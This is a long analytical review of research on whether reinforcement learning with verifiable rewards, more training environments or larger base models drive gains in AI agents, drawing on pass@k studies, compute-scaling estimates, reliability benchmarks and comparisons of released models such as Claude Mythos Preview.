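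They also found that part of RLVR's early gain comes from teaching models to put the answer where the grader checks for it, which has little to do with reasoning. When they accepted a correct answer in any marked box in the response, base models scored higher on every benchmark. This effect probably inflates the gains in Yue and colleagues' experiments too, because they gave the base models no worked examples to show the expected format.

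Quiz questions are a cleaner test than mathematics because models can seldom reason their way to a fact they don't know. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on three sets of such questions. The trained models did much better with up to 64 attempts, but the gap narrowed as attempts approached 256. Training had mostly made it easier for the models to retrieve facts they already knew.

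Some researchers have looked for new abilities inside the network. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features, patterns of activity linked to reasoning, that had no measurable role early in training but a clear one by the end. The paper presents them as behaviours that RLVR built from scratch. But a feature that the base model had but rarely used would look the same, so this is weak evidence of a new ability compared with the trained model solving a problem that it could not solve before.

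### Experiments that control the pretraining

Nobody outside the company knows exactly what Qwen's pretraining data contained, so it is hard to tell what would be new to the model. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by training tiny models, with 100 million parameters, from scratch on only computer-generated word problems. (This is a different Yue.) A problem's difficulty depended on how many arithmetic operations it involved. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, which rules out lucky guesses.

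They pretrained on problems with 2 to 10 operations and then trained with GRPO on several ranges of difficulty. On problems of the pretrained length, pass@1 rose but pass@128 didn't, as in the Tsinghua study. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 on problems of that length and also on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost never solved. The gains reached 42%, but they disappeared when the training problems were too easy or much too hard.

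This is the best evidence that RLVR can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model, but the gain may still have been in reliability. Suppose a model gets each operation right 70% of the time. It then solves an 18-operation problem in 0.16% of attempts, and has only a 19% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. If practice raises its accuracy per operation to 85%, at least one of 128 attempts will almost always succeed. Greater accuracy on steps the model could already do would then look like a new ability on long problems. The distinction may hardly matter for agents, because so much of their work consists of long sequences of familiar steps.

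Another experiment varied how often pretraining included simple problems in a particular setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When such problems made up 0.1% of the data or less, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to that setting. At 1% it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. So pretraining had to include some examples from the setting, but only a small share. The 1% figure can't apply directly to large models, because hardly any program or profession could account for 1% of their pretraining data, which for Qwen 3 was 36 trillion tokens, according to Nesov. It seems more likely that a model needs some minimum number of examples, or that larger models need a smaller share.

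The group also divided a fixed amount of compute between reinforcement learning and midtraining, which here meant more next-token prediction on problems near the limit of the model's ability. The combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. If this holds for large models, a laboratory that stops getting gains from reinforcement learning could add midtraining, which is cheaper than training a new base model. Successful rollouts from its environments could supply some of the data.

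### Longer training, larger models and agents

Yue and colleagues may have tested models whose training stopped too soon. NVIDIA's researchers have argued for prolonged reinforcement learning, or ProRL. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a related report from the company, describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 tasks in five domains. Progress stalled several times, and the researchers restarted it by resetting the copy of the model that training uses as an anchor, sometimes also adding new data or changing the reward. Average pass@1 improved by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% in logic puzzles.

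These figures show that an early plateau can be temporary. They don't show whether the model gained new abilities, because pass@1 would rise under either explanation. The large gain on puzzles, if the starting model had seen few of them, fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning helps most where earlier training has left room for improvement. The starting model was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so it had already learned a good deal from a stronger model.

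Larger models have so far behaved much like small ones. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) compared Qwen models on six benchmarks. At 7 billion parameters, RLVR raised pass@1 from 37.9% to 51.0%, while pass@64 went from 75.4% to 76.0%. At 14 billion, pass@1 rose from 37.7% to 54.6% and pass@64 stayed at 77.4%. The two base models were about equally accurate on a single attempt, but the larger one gained more from training, so a base model's single-attempt accuracy seems to be a poor predictor of how much reinforcement learning will improve it.

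*LUMOS* (2026) compared RLVR with fine-tuning on worked solutions. RLVR's advantage was very large at 7 billion parameters and much smaller at 32 billion. *LUMOS* infers that RLVR builds reasoning ability in small models but only improves sampling in larger ones. If so, we should expect less from RLVR as models grow. But the larger RLVR model already scored 88% on one of the grade-school benchmarks, so limited room for improvement could explain much of the narrowing.

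The forecasting dispute is about agents, for which there is little evidence. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model a search tool and trained it with GRPO on 200 questions. Some test questions required two successive searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each question, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 such questions and the original model solved 77. The gap grew with the number of attempts, the reverse of the Tsinghua pattern, and the researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had taught the agent something new.

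A net gain of four questions is weak evidence. The trained agent gained five and lost one, and if each change were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. On mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, it gained three and lost three. With a single attempt, the trained agent did slightly worse than the original, 33.5% against 36.3%, which is odd for training that rewards success. Zhai and colleagues' analysis found that training had shifted the agent toward the better of its existing strategies without adding many new ones. Their comparison with imitation learning is stronger evidence. A model trained to copy expert solutions to the same 200 questions solved only 73. The agent trained with reinforcement learning solved nine that this model missed, and missed only one that the model solved.

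### What more compute buys

Even if RLVR can add abilities, it may do so at a price that nobody can pay. Khatri and colleagues measured the returns in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve as compute grows, and that a curve fitted to the early part of a run predicts the rest well. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, gives the formula:

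r(C) = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, r₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute that achieves half the total gain, and B is the steepness of the rise. A model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and B = 1, reaches 40% at C_mid and 56% at ten times that compute. The next tenfold increase brings it only to 59.6%.

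Khatri and colleagues ran one training recipe for 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters, and for 50,000 on a much larger model. The larger model had a higher ceiling, and according to the survey it matched the smaller model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, not counting the extra compute used to pretrain it. This supports the view that the base model sets the limit, although longer answers and larger batches also raised the ceiling. This ceiling, A, is a limit on the average success rate, whereas Yue and colleagues were concerned with the limit on what the model can ever solve.

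In October 2025, Toby Ord estimated that a gain the size of a GPT generation would take about a million times more reinforcement-learning compute. He started from OpenAI's charts for o1, in which 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised the score on AIME from about 33% to 66%, while letting the model think 100 times longer when answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. Reinforcement learning therefore needed about twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Others had estimated that 1,000 times more thinking improves performance about as much as 100 times more pretraining compute, which is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, up to GPT-4. A 1,000-fold increase is three tenfold increases, so reinforcement learning would need six, or a factor of a million.

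Ord argued that laboratories had still done well out of reinforcement learning because they started out spending almost nothing on it. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds about 9% to the total training bill when it initially costs 1% as much as pretraining, but multiplies the bill by 5.5 when the two initially cost the same. Ord thought that the leading laboratories were near the point of equal spending and that cheap gains from reinforcement learning were almost over.

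The estimate of a million depends on rough exchange rates, and small changes in them change it greatly. If reinforcement learning needed 1.5 times as many factors of ten as thinking time, instead of twice as many, the estimate would be about 30,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, and the scores come from a single mathematics competition. Ord found support in a later chart that placed o1 and o3 on one line, but Nesov thought the two models probably had different base models. If they did, some of the gain came from pretraining, and reinforcement learning scales even worse than Ord supposed.

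Better methods and cheaper chips would reduce the cost, but perhaps not fast enough. If methods improve threefold a year and hardware gives 1.4 times more compute per dollar each year (the Epoch AI estimate that Nesov uses), a millionfold increase would still take nearly ten years at constant spending.

A more serious objection is that Ord's charts show the returns to more reinforcement learning on competition mathematics, a field where OpenAI's models had already had a lot of it. In a field where a model has had none, the first tenfold increase takes very little compute and may bring a large gain. A laboratory that adds environments for accounting, then for chip design, can get these early gains in each field. Ord's estimate is a good argument against expecting much from ever more compute on the same tasks, but a much weaker one against a forecast that relies on new environments, unless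 the gains in each field turn out to be small or don't carry over to other fields.

### From small models to frontier systems

RLVR has raised models' success rate on a single attempt far more than it has widened the range of problems they can solve. This has held for models from 7 to 32 billion parameters and for mathematics, code and image problems. It will probably hold for frontier models too, because the usual algorithm learns only from tasks that the model sometimes solves, whatever the model's size.

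These experiments don't establish how high the ceiling is for frontier laboratories, which train on a much larger scale. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the training systems of 2024 at about 100,000 H100 chips, and such a system would complete Khatri and colleagues' longest run in roughly an hour. Frontier agents also practise on far more varied tasks than competition problems or searches over ten paragraphs. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI drew 18 months of gains from a single base model, further training can improve a strong base model much more than a few hundred steps on a small one would suggest.

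These experiments keep the base model fixed, but in practice it changes. When a laboratory adds successful rollouts to midtraining, the model trains on solutions it once found only rarely, and the next round of reinforcement learning starts from a stronger model. A laboratory could estimate how much room for improvement is left by comparing the current agent's pass@1 with the pass@k of the model it started from, on tasks with dependable graders. A wide gap would favour spending on environments and training methods, and a narrow one a new base model. Outsiders seldom see either number for a frontier system.

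## Experiments that vary the number of environments or the size of the model

If training environments limit agents, training a model in more of them should improve its performance on tasks it wasn't trained on. If the base model limits them, a larger model should make fewer mistakes, even on tasks it has fully learned. Researchers have tested both predictions, but usually one at a time and mostly on models far smaller than those forecasters care about.

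### Practising in more environments

Adding environments is different from adding tasks. A company could write 10,000 tasks for one simulated airline booking system, and an agent trained on them would get very good at using it. The agent might also pick up habits that work only there, such as assuming that a cancelled ticket always triggers a refund. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) makes this argument formally. Let V(E) be the agent's expected score in environment E. A general agent needs a high average of V(E) over all the environments it might encounter, and that average can stay low even as adding tasks in a single environment E₀ raises V(E₀).

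We can't tell from the argument how large the effect is. *RLVE* (2025) measured it for reasoning problems by training four models on successively larger collections of environments and testing them on 50 held-out environments. All four did better on the held-out environments as the collection grew. Even a single environment could generate unlimited problems, so models trained on few environments lacked variety but had no shortage of problems to practice on.

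Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for ByteDance, which develops its own models, drew a similar curve for agents that use tools in *Agent-World*. They used AI agents to build 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. One agent searched the web for data on a theme and put it in a database, and another wrote and tested the tools for using that database. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on increasing numbers of these environments. The tests covered database work, web search, multi-turn function calls and airline customer service, and the training did not target any of them. The average score rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all 1,978, and most of the gain came by 500 environments.

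That probably overstates what the environments contributed. The starting score is for Qwen3-8B as released, but training began by having the model imitate 40,000 rollouts from a stronger ByteDance model, so some of the gain probably comes from distillation. Web search, where the score rose from 7% to 47%, also accounts for half of the average gain. Results elsewhere were uneven. On MCP-Mark, a benchmark of work in real software, the fully trained model scored 19.1% on database tasks but under 5% on GitHub, Notion and web-browser tasks. On one set of simple function calls, its score fell from 90.2% to 83.3%.

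*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a related experiment on a much larger model. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, generated 1,827 environments for general agent work, such as planning a trip within a budget, with 4,417 tasks in total. It then applied reinforcement learning, using only these tasks, to a version of its model that had not yet had any. The model improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments and tools were new to it. Another version, trained with reinforcement learning only on code and search, showed no improvement on the same benchmarks.

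This experiment varied the kind of environment, not the number, and the two models may have differed in other ways. Still, it suggests that the number of tasks is a poor predictor of what an agent will learn. The training set for the finished DeepSeek-V3.2 has 17 times as many code and search tasks as general ones.

DeepSeek also kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. A stronger base model would presumably have let it keep more of the hard ones. The company attributes its model's narrower knowledge of the world to smaller total training compute and plans to do more pretraining, so it evidently thinks it needs more than better environments.

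### How far the gains carry over

Some of these tests are only partly "unseen". τ²-bench, which both teams used, simulates customer service in retail, telecoms and airlines. The agent calls tools that read and change a database, and the grader checks the result. The generated environments work in much the same way. A model that improves on τ²-bench has learned to handle unfamiliar tools, which is useful, but it is still doing a familiar kind of work.

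Evidence on transfer to less similar tasks is mixed. Dong and colleagues report that their 8-billion-parameter model also improved at software engineering and web research and did not get worse at mathematics. But EnvScaler, trained from the same base model, Qwen3-8B, on other generated environments, did worse than Qwen3-8B on software engineering and on one benchmark of command-line work. Adding environments can evidently make an agent worse at tasks the environments don't cover.

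*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It compared training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write code on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training it on 20,000 synthetic problems spread over four environments. The more varied synthetic set gave better results on mathematics, which neither set covered. It also gave a higher pass@10 on the coding benchmark, which suggests that variety may counteract some of the narrowing that RLVR causes. But the two sets also differed in where the problems came from, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

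### Diminishing returns and better targeting

Several of these studies report diminishing returns, but judging that claim requires accounting for how many environments each step adds. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained agents on 50, 75 and 85 environments and found a larger gain from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85. It suggests that the later environments overlapped with the earlier ones. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the first would help two and a half times as much even if every environment were equally valuable.

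The flattening in *Agent-World* is more convincing because the last step, from 500 environments to 1,978, was large. But it was only a fourfold increase, while the increase from 10 to 100 was tenfold. If each doubling of the collection brings a similar gain, a laboratory that adds a fixed number of environments every month will get smaller and smaller gains. To keep improving at a steady rate, it would have to grow the collection exponentially or choose each new environment better.

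Choosing environments that target an agent's weaknesses seems to help. Dong and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter agent in environments they had set aside, had another AI diagnose its failures, and generated new practice tasks for its weak spots. One round of this raised its τ²-bench score from 60.2% to 63.5%, and a second raised it to 65.4%. *EnvHarness* (2026) tested targeting without changing the model's weights. Its software extracted short written lessons from practice environments and gave the agent the relevant ones at test time. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, lessons from targeted environments led to a higher score than lessons from the same number of ordinary environments, which led to a score of 52.1%. With lessons from automatically generated environments without targeting, the score was 50.4%.

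A frozen model can benefit from written advice in this way. Such advice can supply a missing fact or procedure, but it seems unlikely to prevent random slips. So at least some of what agents gain from environments is knowledge of how to do particular kinds of work.

### Larger models at work they already understand

Testing whether larger models are more reliable requires a task that a model can't fail for lack of knowledge. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) devised such a task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it is given one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The model gets the knowledge it needs from the dictionary and the plan from the sequence of words, so it only has to carry out the plan.

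The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. In the main experiment, the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family got the first step right almost every time, but their totals soon went wrong. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that drop.

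In both families, larger models kept the total correct for clearly more turns, and the benefit showed no sign of shrinking across the sizes tested. Most of these models would have scored the same on a benchmark of single steps. This fits Nesov's expectation well, because the models already had the skill and the larger ones used it more reliably.

This doesn't show that only a bigger model could have done so, because nobody had trained these models on the task, and Sinha and colleagues say that fine-tuning on it might change the results. The largest model in each family was only seven or eight times the size of the smallest. An agent doing real work would write a one-line program to add the numbers.

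The researchers also tried to get the benefits of a larger model from a smaller one, by sampling several answers per turn from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and taking a majority vote. This helped only slightly and did not match a larger model. Voting can't correct errors that most of the samples share, so the larger model's advantage probably came from more than making fewer random errors.

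### Errors that lead to more errors

The models' error rate rose as the task went on. One possible reason is that the record of earlier turns was getting longer, which is known to degrade performance. Another is that the record contained more and more mistakes. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

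When the record contained no errors, larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect even on long tasks. The more errors the researchers inserted, the further accuracy fell, including in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning and suspect that it comes from pretraining, since the most likely continuation of a long run of wrong answers is another wrong answer.

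Increasing model size did not eliminate self-conditioning, but training models to reason apparently did. At turn 100, Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were equally accurate whether all their earlier answers were right or all were wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the correct answer instead of a plausible continuation. The software also removes their earlier reasoning from the record, so they work through each turn afresh, which may explain part of the result. For non-thinking models, deleting older turns reduced self-conditioning. Telling models to check their previous answers worked less well, because the checks used up space and contained errors of their own.

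Researchers dispute whether an agent's hazard falls during a task. Hamilton inferred from METR's data that it does, but in these results it rose for models without reasoning training, at least on this task. The results for those models do support his other conclusion, that larger models err less but don't recover better. For thinking models, a constant error rate looks like a more reasonable assumption.

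Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Models were asked to add up the numbers assigned to several words at once, with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, the very large DeepSeek-V3 could handle no more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, its thinking version, handled more than 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. Part of this gain comes simply from letting the model write down intermediate results. Even so, a laboratory that wanted longer execution would have gained much more by adding reasoning to its existing base model than by waiting for a larger one.

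It is harder to say whether self-conditioning matters as much in ordinary agent work. Sinha and colleagues read failed attempts on three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures looked like self-conditioning, for example because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. They acknowledge that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

### Measuring the reliability of released agents

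Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at reliability in finished products. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research and file-handling tasks, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers defined twelve measures in four groups:

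- Consistency covers whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, take similar actions and use similar resources.
- Robustness covers how well accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rephrases the instructions.
- Predictability covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher when it succeeds than when it fails.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules, such as by refunding the wrong amount, and how much harm results.

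An overall score averages the first three groups. It leaves out safety, because an average could hide rare disasters.

Over two years of releases, this score rose much less than accuracy did, improving moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Recent models did better on some components, estimating their chances of success more accurately and breaking fewer rules. Most models also cope well with simulated tool failures. But they still have trouble with reworded instructions, and whether an agent succeeds at a given task still varies considerably between attempts. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more between attempts.

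A larger model can score lower on this consistency measure even if it solves more tasks reliably, so the result doesn't rule out that scale improves reliability. The measure for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A task therefore scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it. Suppose a small model always solves 30 tasks out of 100 and never solves the rest. Its consistency is 1. A larger model always solves 60, solves 20 half the time and never solves the other 20. Over five attempts its consistency would be about 0.84, although it is at least as good on every task. The share of tasks solved five times out of five would be 30% for the small model and 61% for the large one.

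Rabanser and colleagues' formula is defensible for their purpose, which is to measure reliability separately from ability. For forecasting when people can hand over whole jobs, the share of tasks that an agent solves every time matters more. An agent can improve greatly on that measure while its consistency score falls.

We also can't tell from the study what base models contribute, because the companies don't publish the sizes of most of these models and they change more than the base model between releases. Rabanser and colleagues did find that reasoning models are generally more reliable than others, which is consistent with the results on self-conditioning.

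### Spare routes inside the network

Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more reliable because they contain several internal circuits that do the same job, so their combined output errs less often. This is the most literal reading of Nesov's "redundant reliability". Researchers can look for such redundancy by disabling part of a network and checking whether other parts compensate.

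In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), researchers disabled individual attention layers, which move information between the words of a text, while a model recalled facts. Another layer often made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so might teach it to cope with damage. This kind of redundancy therefore seems to arise without anyone aiming for it.

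*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studied smaller components, called attention heads. Each head contributes directly to the score that the model gives to the next token. If a head contributes 1.0 and disabling it lowers the score by only 0.3, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.7 (the numbers are invented). Across a million tokens of text, many heads in the later layers of the tested models benefited from such self-repair, but the repair was rarely complete. It occurred even for heads in the final layer, so part of it must come from something other than later attention layers taking over.

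This is fairly weak support for the view that larger models are more reliable because they are more redundant. The head-by-head results include Pythia-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, so the presence of self-repair alone can't explain why a model with 32 billion parameters outperforms one with 8 billion. For the view to hold, redundancy would have to increase with size and protect against the mistakes that agents make. When a researcher disables one head, the others can compensate because they still have the correct information, but if a model misreads an instruction, all its circuits may be working from the same misreading.

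A more direct test would disable the same share of components in models of several sizes during a task like the running total, then count the extra errors. The explanation would be much more credible if larger models lost less accuracy and the models that lost the least also lasted longest with all components intact.

### The missing grid

An experiment that changes only the environments can't show whether a better base model would have gained more from them. An experiment that changes only the model's size can't show whether practice would have closed the gap. Forecasters need both to vary in the same experiment. The main results in *Agent-World* contain a small corner of such a grid, in which the arrows lead from the released Qwen3 model to the version with extra training:

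| Qwen3 model | τ²-bench | BFCL V4 (function calls) | MCP-Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 26.2% → 61.8% | 40.4% → 51.4% | 2.4% → 8.9% |
| 14 billion | 32.4% → 65.4% | 41.0% → 55.8% | 3.4% → 13.3% |
| 32 billion | 44.9% → ? | 46.7% → ? | 7.5% → ? |
| 235 billion | 58.5% → ? | 47.9% → ? | 5.8% → ? |

After training, the smallest model beats the largest released one on all three benchmarks. On these tasks, practice improved scores more than a 29-fold increase in size did, although the increase in computation was much smaller because the largest model uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for any one token. It is less clear whether size and practice reinforce each other. The 14-billion-parameter model gained more than the smaller one on two benchmarks and less on the third, but its scores include the two extra rounds of targeted practice. The results shown as question marks matter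 most for forecasting. If the 235-billion-parameter model gained as much from practice as the small ones, the effects of size and practice would add up, whereas a larger gain would mean that each increases the benefit of the other.

*RLVE* comes nearer to a full grid, with four models and growing collections of environments, but it covers reasoning problems rather than agent tasks. Other academic work is on a similar scale. For example, *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) used two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and five environments, including a simulated shop and a household.

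At frontier scale, a laboratory could pretrain three base models, each with ten times the compute of the last, and train a separate copy of each on collections of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 environments. It would test the nine resulting agents in fields the environments cover and in fields they don't, with enough repeated attempts to tell slips from missing skills. If environments are the limit, more environments should help every base model about equally, and a larger base model should add little. If the base model is the limit, the larger collections should make little difference to the smallest model, because it fails too often to learn from the harder tasks. Gains in fields without environments would have to come mainly from the base model or from general habits, such as checking one's work.

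Because of the way GRPO learns, a fixed collection of tasks can be too hard for the smallest base model to learn from and too easy for the largest. The laboratory would need to include tasks of widely varying difficulty in each collection, or adjust the tasks to each model. Adjusting them is more realistic, since laboratories try to do this anyway, but the three base models would then practise on different tasks.

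The total compute depends mainly on how much reinforcement learning each agent gets. The two smaller base models together add only 11% to the pretraining compute, but each base model has to go through reinforcement learning three times. DeepSeek used a little over 10% as much compute for later training as for pretraining. If each agent's reinforcement learning takes 10% of its base model's pretraining compute, the whole grid would need about 1.4 times the compute of pretraining the largest model once. If it takes as much as pretraining, which Ord thought the leading laboratories were approaching, the figure rises to about 4.4, which would be a serious expense even for them. Laboratories may well have run parts of such a grid for their own planning. Publishing results for just the four corners, with the smallest and largest base models each trained on the smallest and largest collections,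 would settle more of the forecasting dispute than another curve that varies only one input.

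## What released models show

No lab has published such a grid, so forecasters use model releases as imperfect natural experiments, comparing the models and asking what changed between them.

A model's size is the hardest to establish. Outsiders usually infer a bigger model from a new name and a higher price. Changes in later training are almost as hard to see. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview covers safety and capabilities in more than 200 pages. Its account of the training process mentions "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" but doesn't give the number of environments or the amount of compute.

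The tests also change from one report to the next. CyScenarioBench measures whether an agent can carry out a multi-stage attack on a simulated network. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists June 2026 scores of 36.7% for Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's July report on Claude Opus 5 used a subset of nine challenges, on which the same two models scored 47.0% and 24.4%. Comparing one model's June score with another's July score would therefore mix the effect of the changed test with the difference between the models.

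Companies also choose when to announce their models, and this affects any rate of progress that outsiders calculate from announcement dates. For example, Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it.

### OpenAI's long run on one base model

OpenAI reportedly used a single base model for 18 months, which is the nearest thing to a frontier experiment with the base model held fixed. SemiAnalysis identifies it as the base model of GPT-4o and claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were also built on it.

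The gains went well beyond competition mathematics. GDPval, a test that OpenAI built with experienced professionals, covers more than 1,000 tasks in 44 occupations, such as filing a tax return or preparing slides for a client. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's rather than with a fixed answer. They rated GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than the professional's about 71% of the time. If the lineage is right, all of these gains were possible with a base model from 2024.

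But OpenAI has not published which base model each of these models was built on, and people who follow the company closely disagree about it. Nesov thought that o1 and o3 probably had different base models. If he is right, progress on a single base model lasted less than 18 months.

Even on SemiAnalysis' account, the base model changed somewhat, because OpenAI pools data from its training programmes and feeds it back into midtraining. The model that entered reinforcement learning for GPT-5 could therefore have been considerably better than the one used for o1, although both descended from GPT-4o. Some of the gain also came from letting models think for longer before answering. Customers benefit from that just as much, but each answer costs more, and the improvement doesn't show that the model has learned anything new.

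Google seems to have done nearly the opposite. SemiAnalysis estimates that the company used less than 5% as much compute for the later training of Gemini 2.5 Pro as for its pretraining, and that it still used comparatively little for the later training of Gemini 3. It credits Google in particular with large gains from scaling up pretraining. So in 2025 Google stayed at the frontier with better base models and not much reinforcement learning, while another company did so by applying a great deal of reinforcement learning to an ageing base model.

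This is hard to reconcile with the view that the whole industry has a single bottleneck. Within the range these companies explored, more of either input could apparently make up for a shortage of the other. Their next steps would also have required very different amounts of extra compute. With later training at 5% of pretraining compute, Google could have increased it tenfold and raised its total compute by only about 43%. OpenAI had already used up much of its room to expand later training with so little extra compute, so it had more reason to go back to pretraining.

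OpenAI had already scaled up pretraining to make a larger base model, GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025 to a mixed reception. The release was a poor test of whether larger base models still improve results, though some people concluded from it that they don't. GPT-4.5 had not had the long reasoning training that o1 had, so people who judged it against reasoning models were comparing a large base model that had little reinforcement learning with smaller ones that had plenty. Nesov's argument is about a large base model with as much reinforcement learning as the small ones, which GPT-4.5 was not. GPT-4.5 does show that a larger base model isn't enough by itself to make an impressive agent, but few people on either side had claimed that it was.

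### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners, mainly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Leaked material had described a new tier of model larger than Opus, previously the top of Anthropic's range. Nine days later the company released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone and, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), admitted that it did not match Mythos. The two models make an unusually good comparison because they come from the same company, were announced close together and apparently differ in size.

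Anthropic tracks its progress with a private version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability on the same scale, so a model can receive a score even if it has taken only some of the tests. Anthropic adds many unpublished benchmarks, so its scores, called the AECI, aren't comparable with Epoch's. Anthropic sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130.

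Up to Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best models followed a fairly straight line, rising about 13.6 points a year. When the company released Opus 4.7, it placed that model about 1.0 point above the line and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above. At the earlier rate, a gain of 5.8 points would take about five months, and a gain of 1.0 point would take less than a month.

Anthropic presented the jump differently in the card for Mythos Preview. It split the history of its best models into an earlier and a later part, fitted a line to each, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three models marked the split. That range is less informative than it looks because, when the split comes at Opus 4.6, the later line is fitted to only two models, announced two months apart. If Anthropic had announced the second one two months later, that slope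 would have been about half as steep.

The size of the jump is also uncertain. Few benchmarks are hard enough to measure a model like Mythos Preview precisely, and Anthropic says that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could raise or lower its score. When Anthropic later compared several models on a smaller set of 11 evaluations, Opus 4.7 scored 154.1, Opus 4.8 scored 155.5 and Mythos Preview scored 158.3. The gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview was 4.2 points, compared with 4.8 before.

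A forecaster has to decide whether Mythos Preview's 5.8-point jump was a single step or the start of a steeper line. A single step would still add 5.8 points after two years, whereas a doubling of the slope would add 27. The next two Opus models both landed on the old line, which favours the single step. If whatever lifted Mythos Preview had sped up all of Anthropic's work, those models should have started to rise above the line, although nine days, or even a couple of months, may have been too short for that to show.

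### Size, research or cybersecurity practice

The simplest explanation for the step is that Mythos is bigger. The AI commentator thezvi argued in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Opus 4.7's place on the line supports this, because it shows how far above the trend a company gets by moving to the larger tier. The comparison controls for a good deal, since both models came from the same company at about the same time, and presumably from similar teams with similar environments.

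The comparison doesn't control for every difference besides size. Anthropic interviewed the people behind Mythos Preview to find out whether AI systems had sped up their own development, and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, which it would not describe publicly. If researchers found a better training method and applied it to Mythos first, some of the gain attributed to size came from that method. The larger model may also have received more reinforcement learning.

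Soon after the announcement, a researcher who trains models elsewhere, and who claimed no inside knowledge, explained the gains differently. The researcher suggested that the larger base model brought a broad but modest improvement, as pretraining usually does. The researcher attributed the dramatic improvement in cybersecurity to training environments, because Anthropic had for the first time seriously trained a model to attack and defend software.

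Cybersecurity suits RLVR extremely well. There is an almost endless supply of free software to attack, checking that an attack worked is much easier than devising one, and Anthropic already had the isolated computers and tools from its work on coding agents. The pattern of gains also seemed to fit, since they were enormous in cybersecurity, large in software engineering and smaller nearly everywhere else. More broadly, the researcher claimed that models have a lot of unused capacity, so a laboratory can quickly raise performance on almost any task it can turn into an environment, as long as it has enough worked examples to get the model past the stage where every attempt fails.

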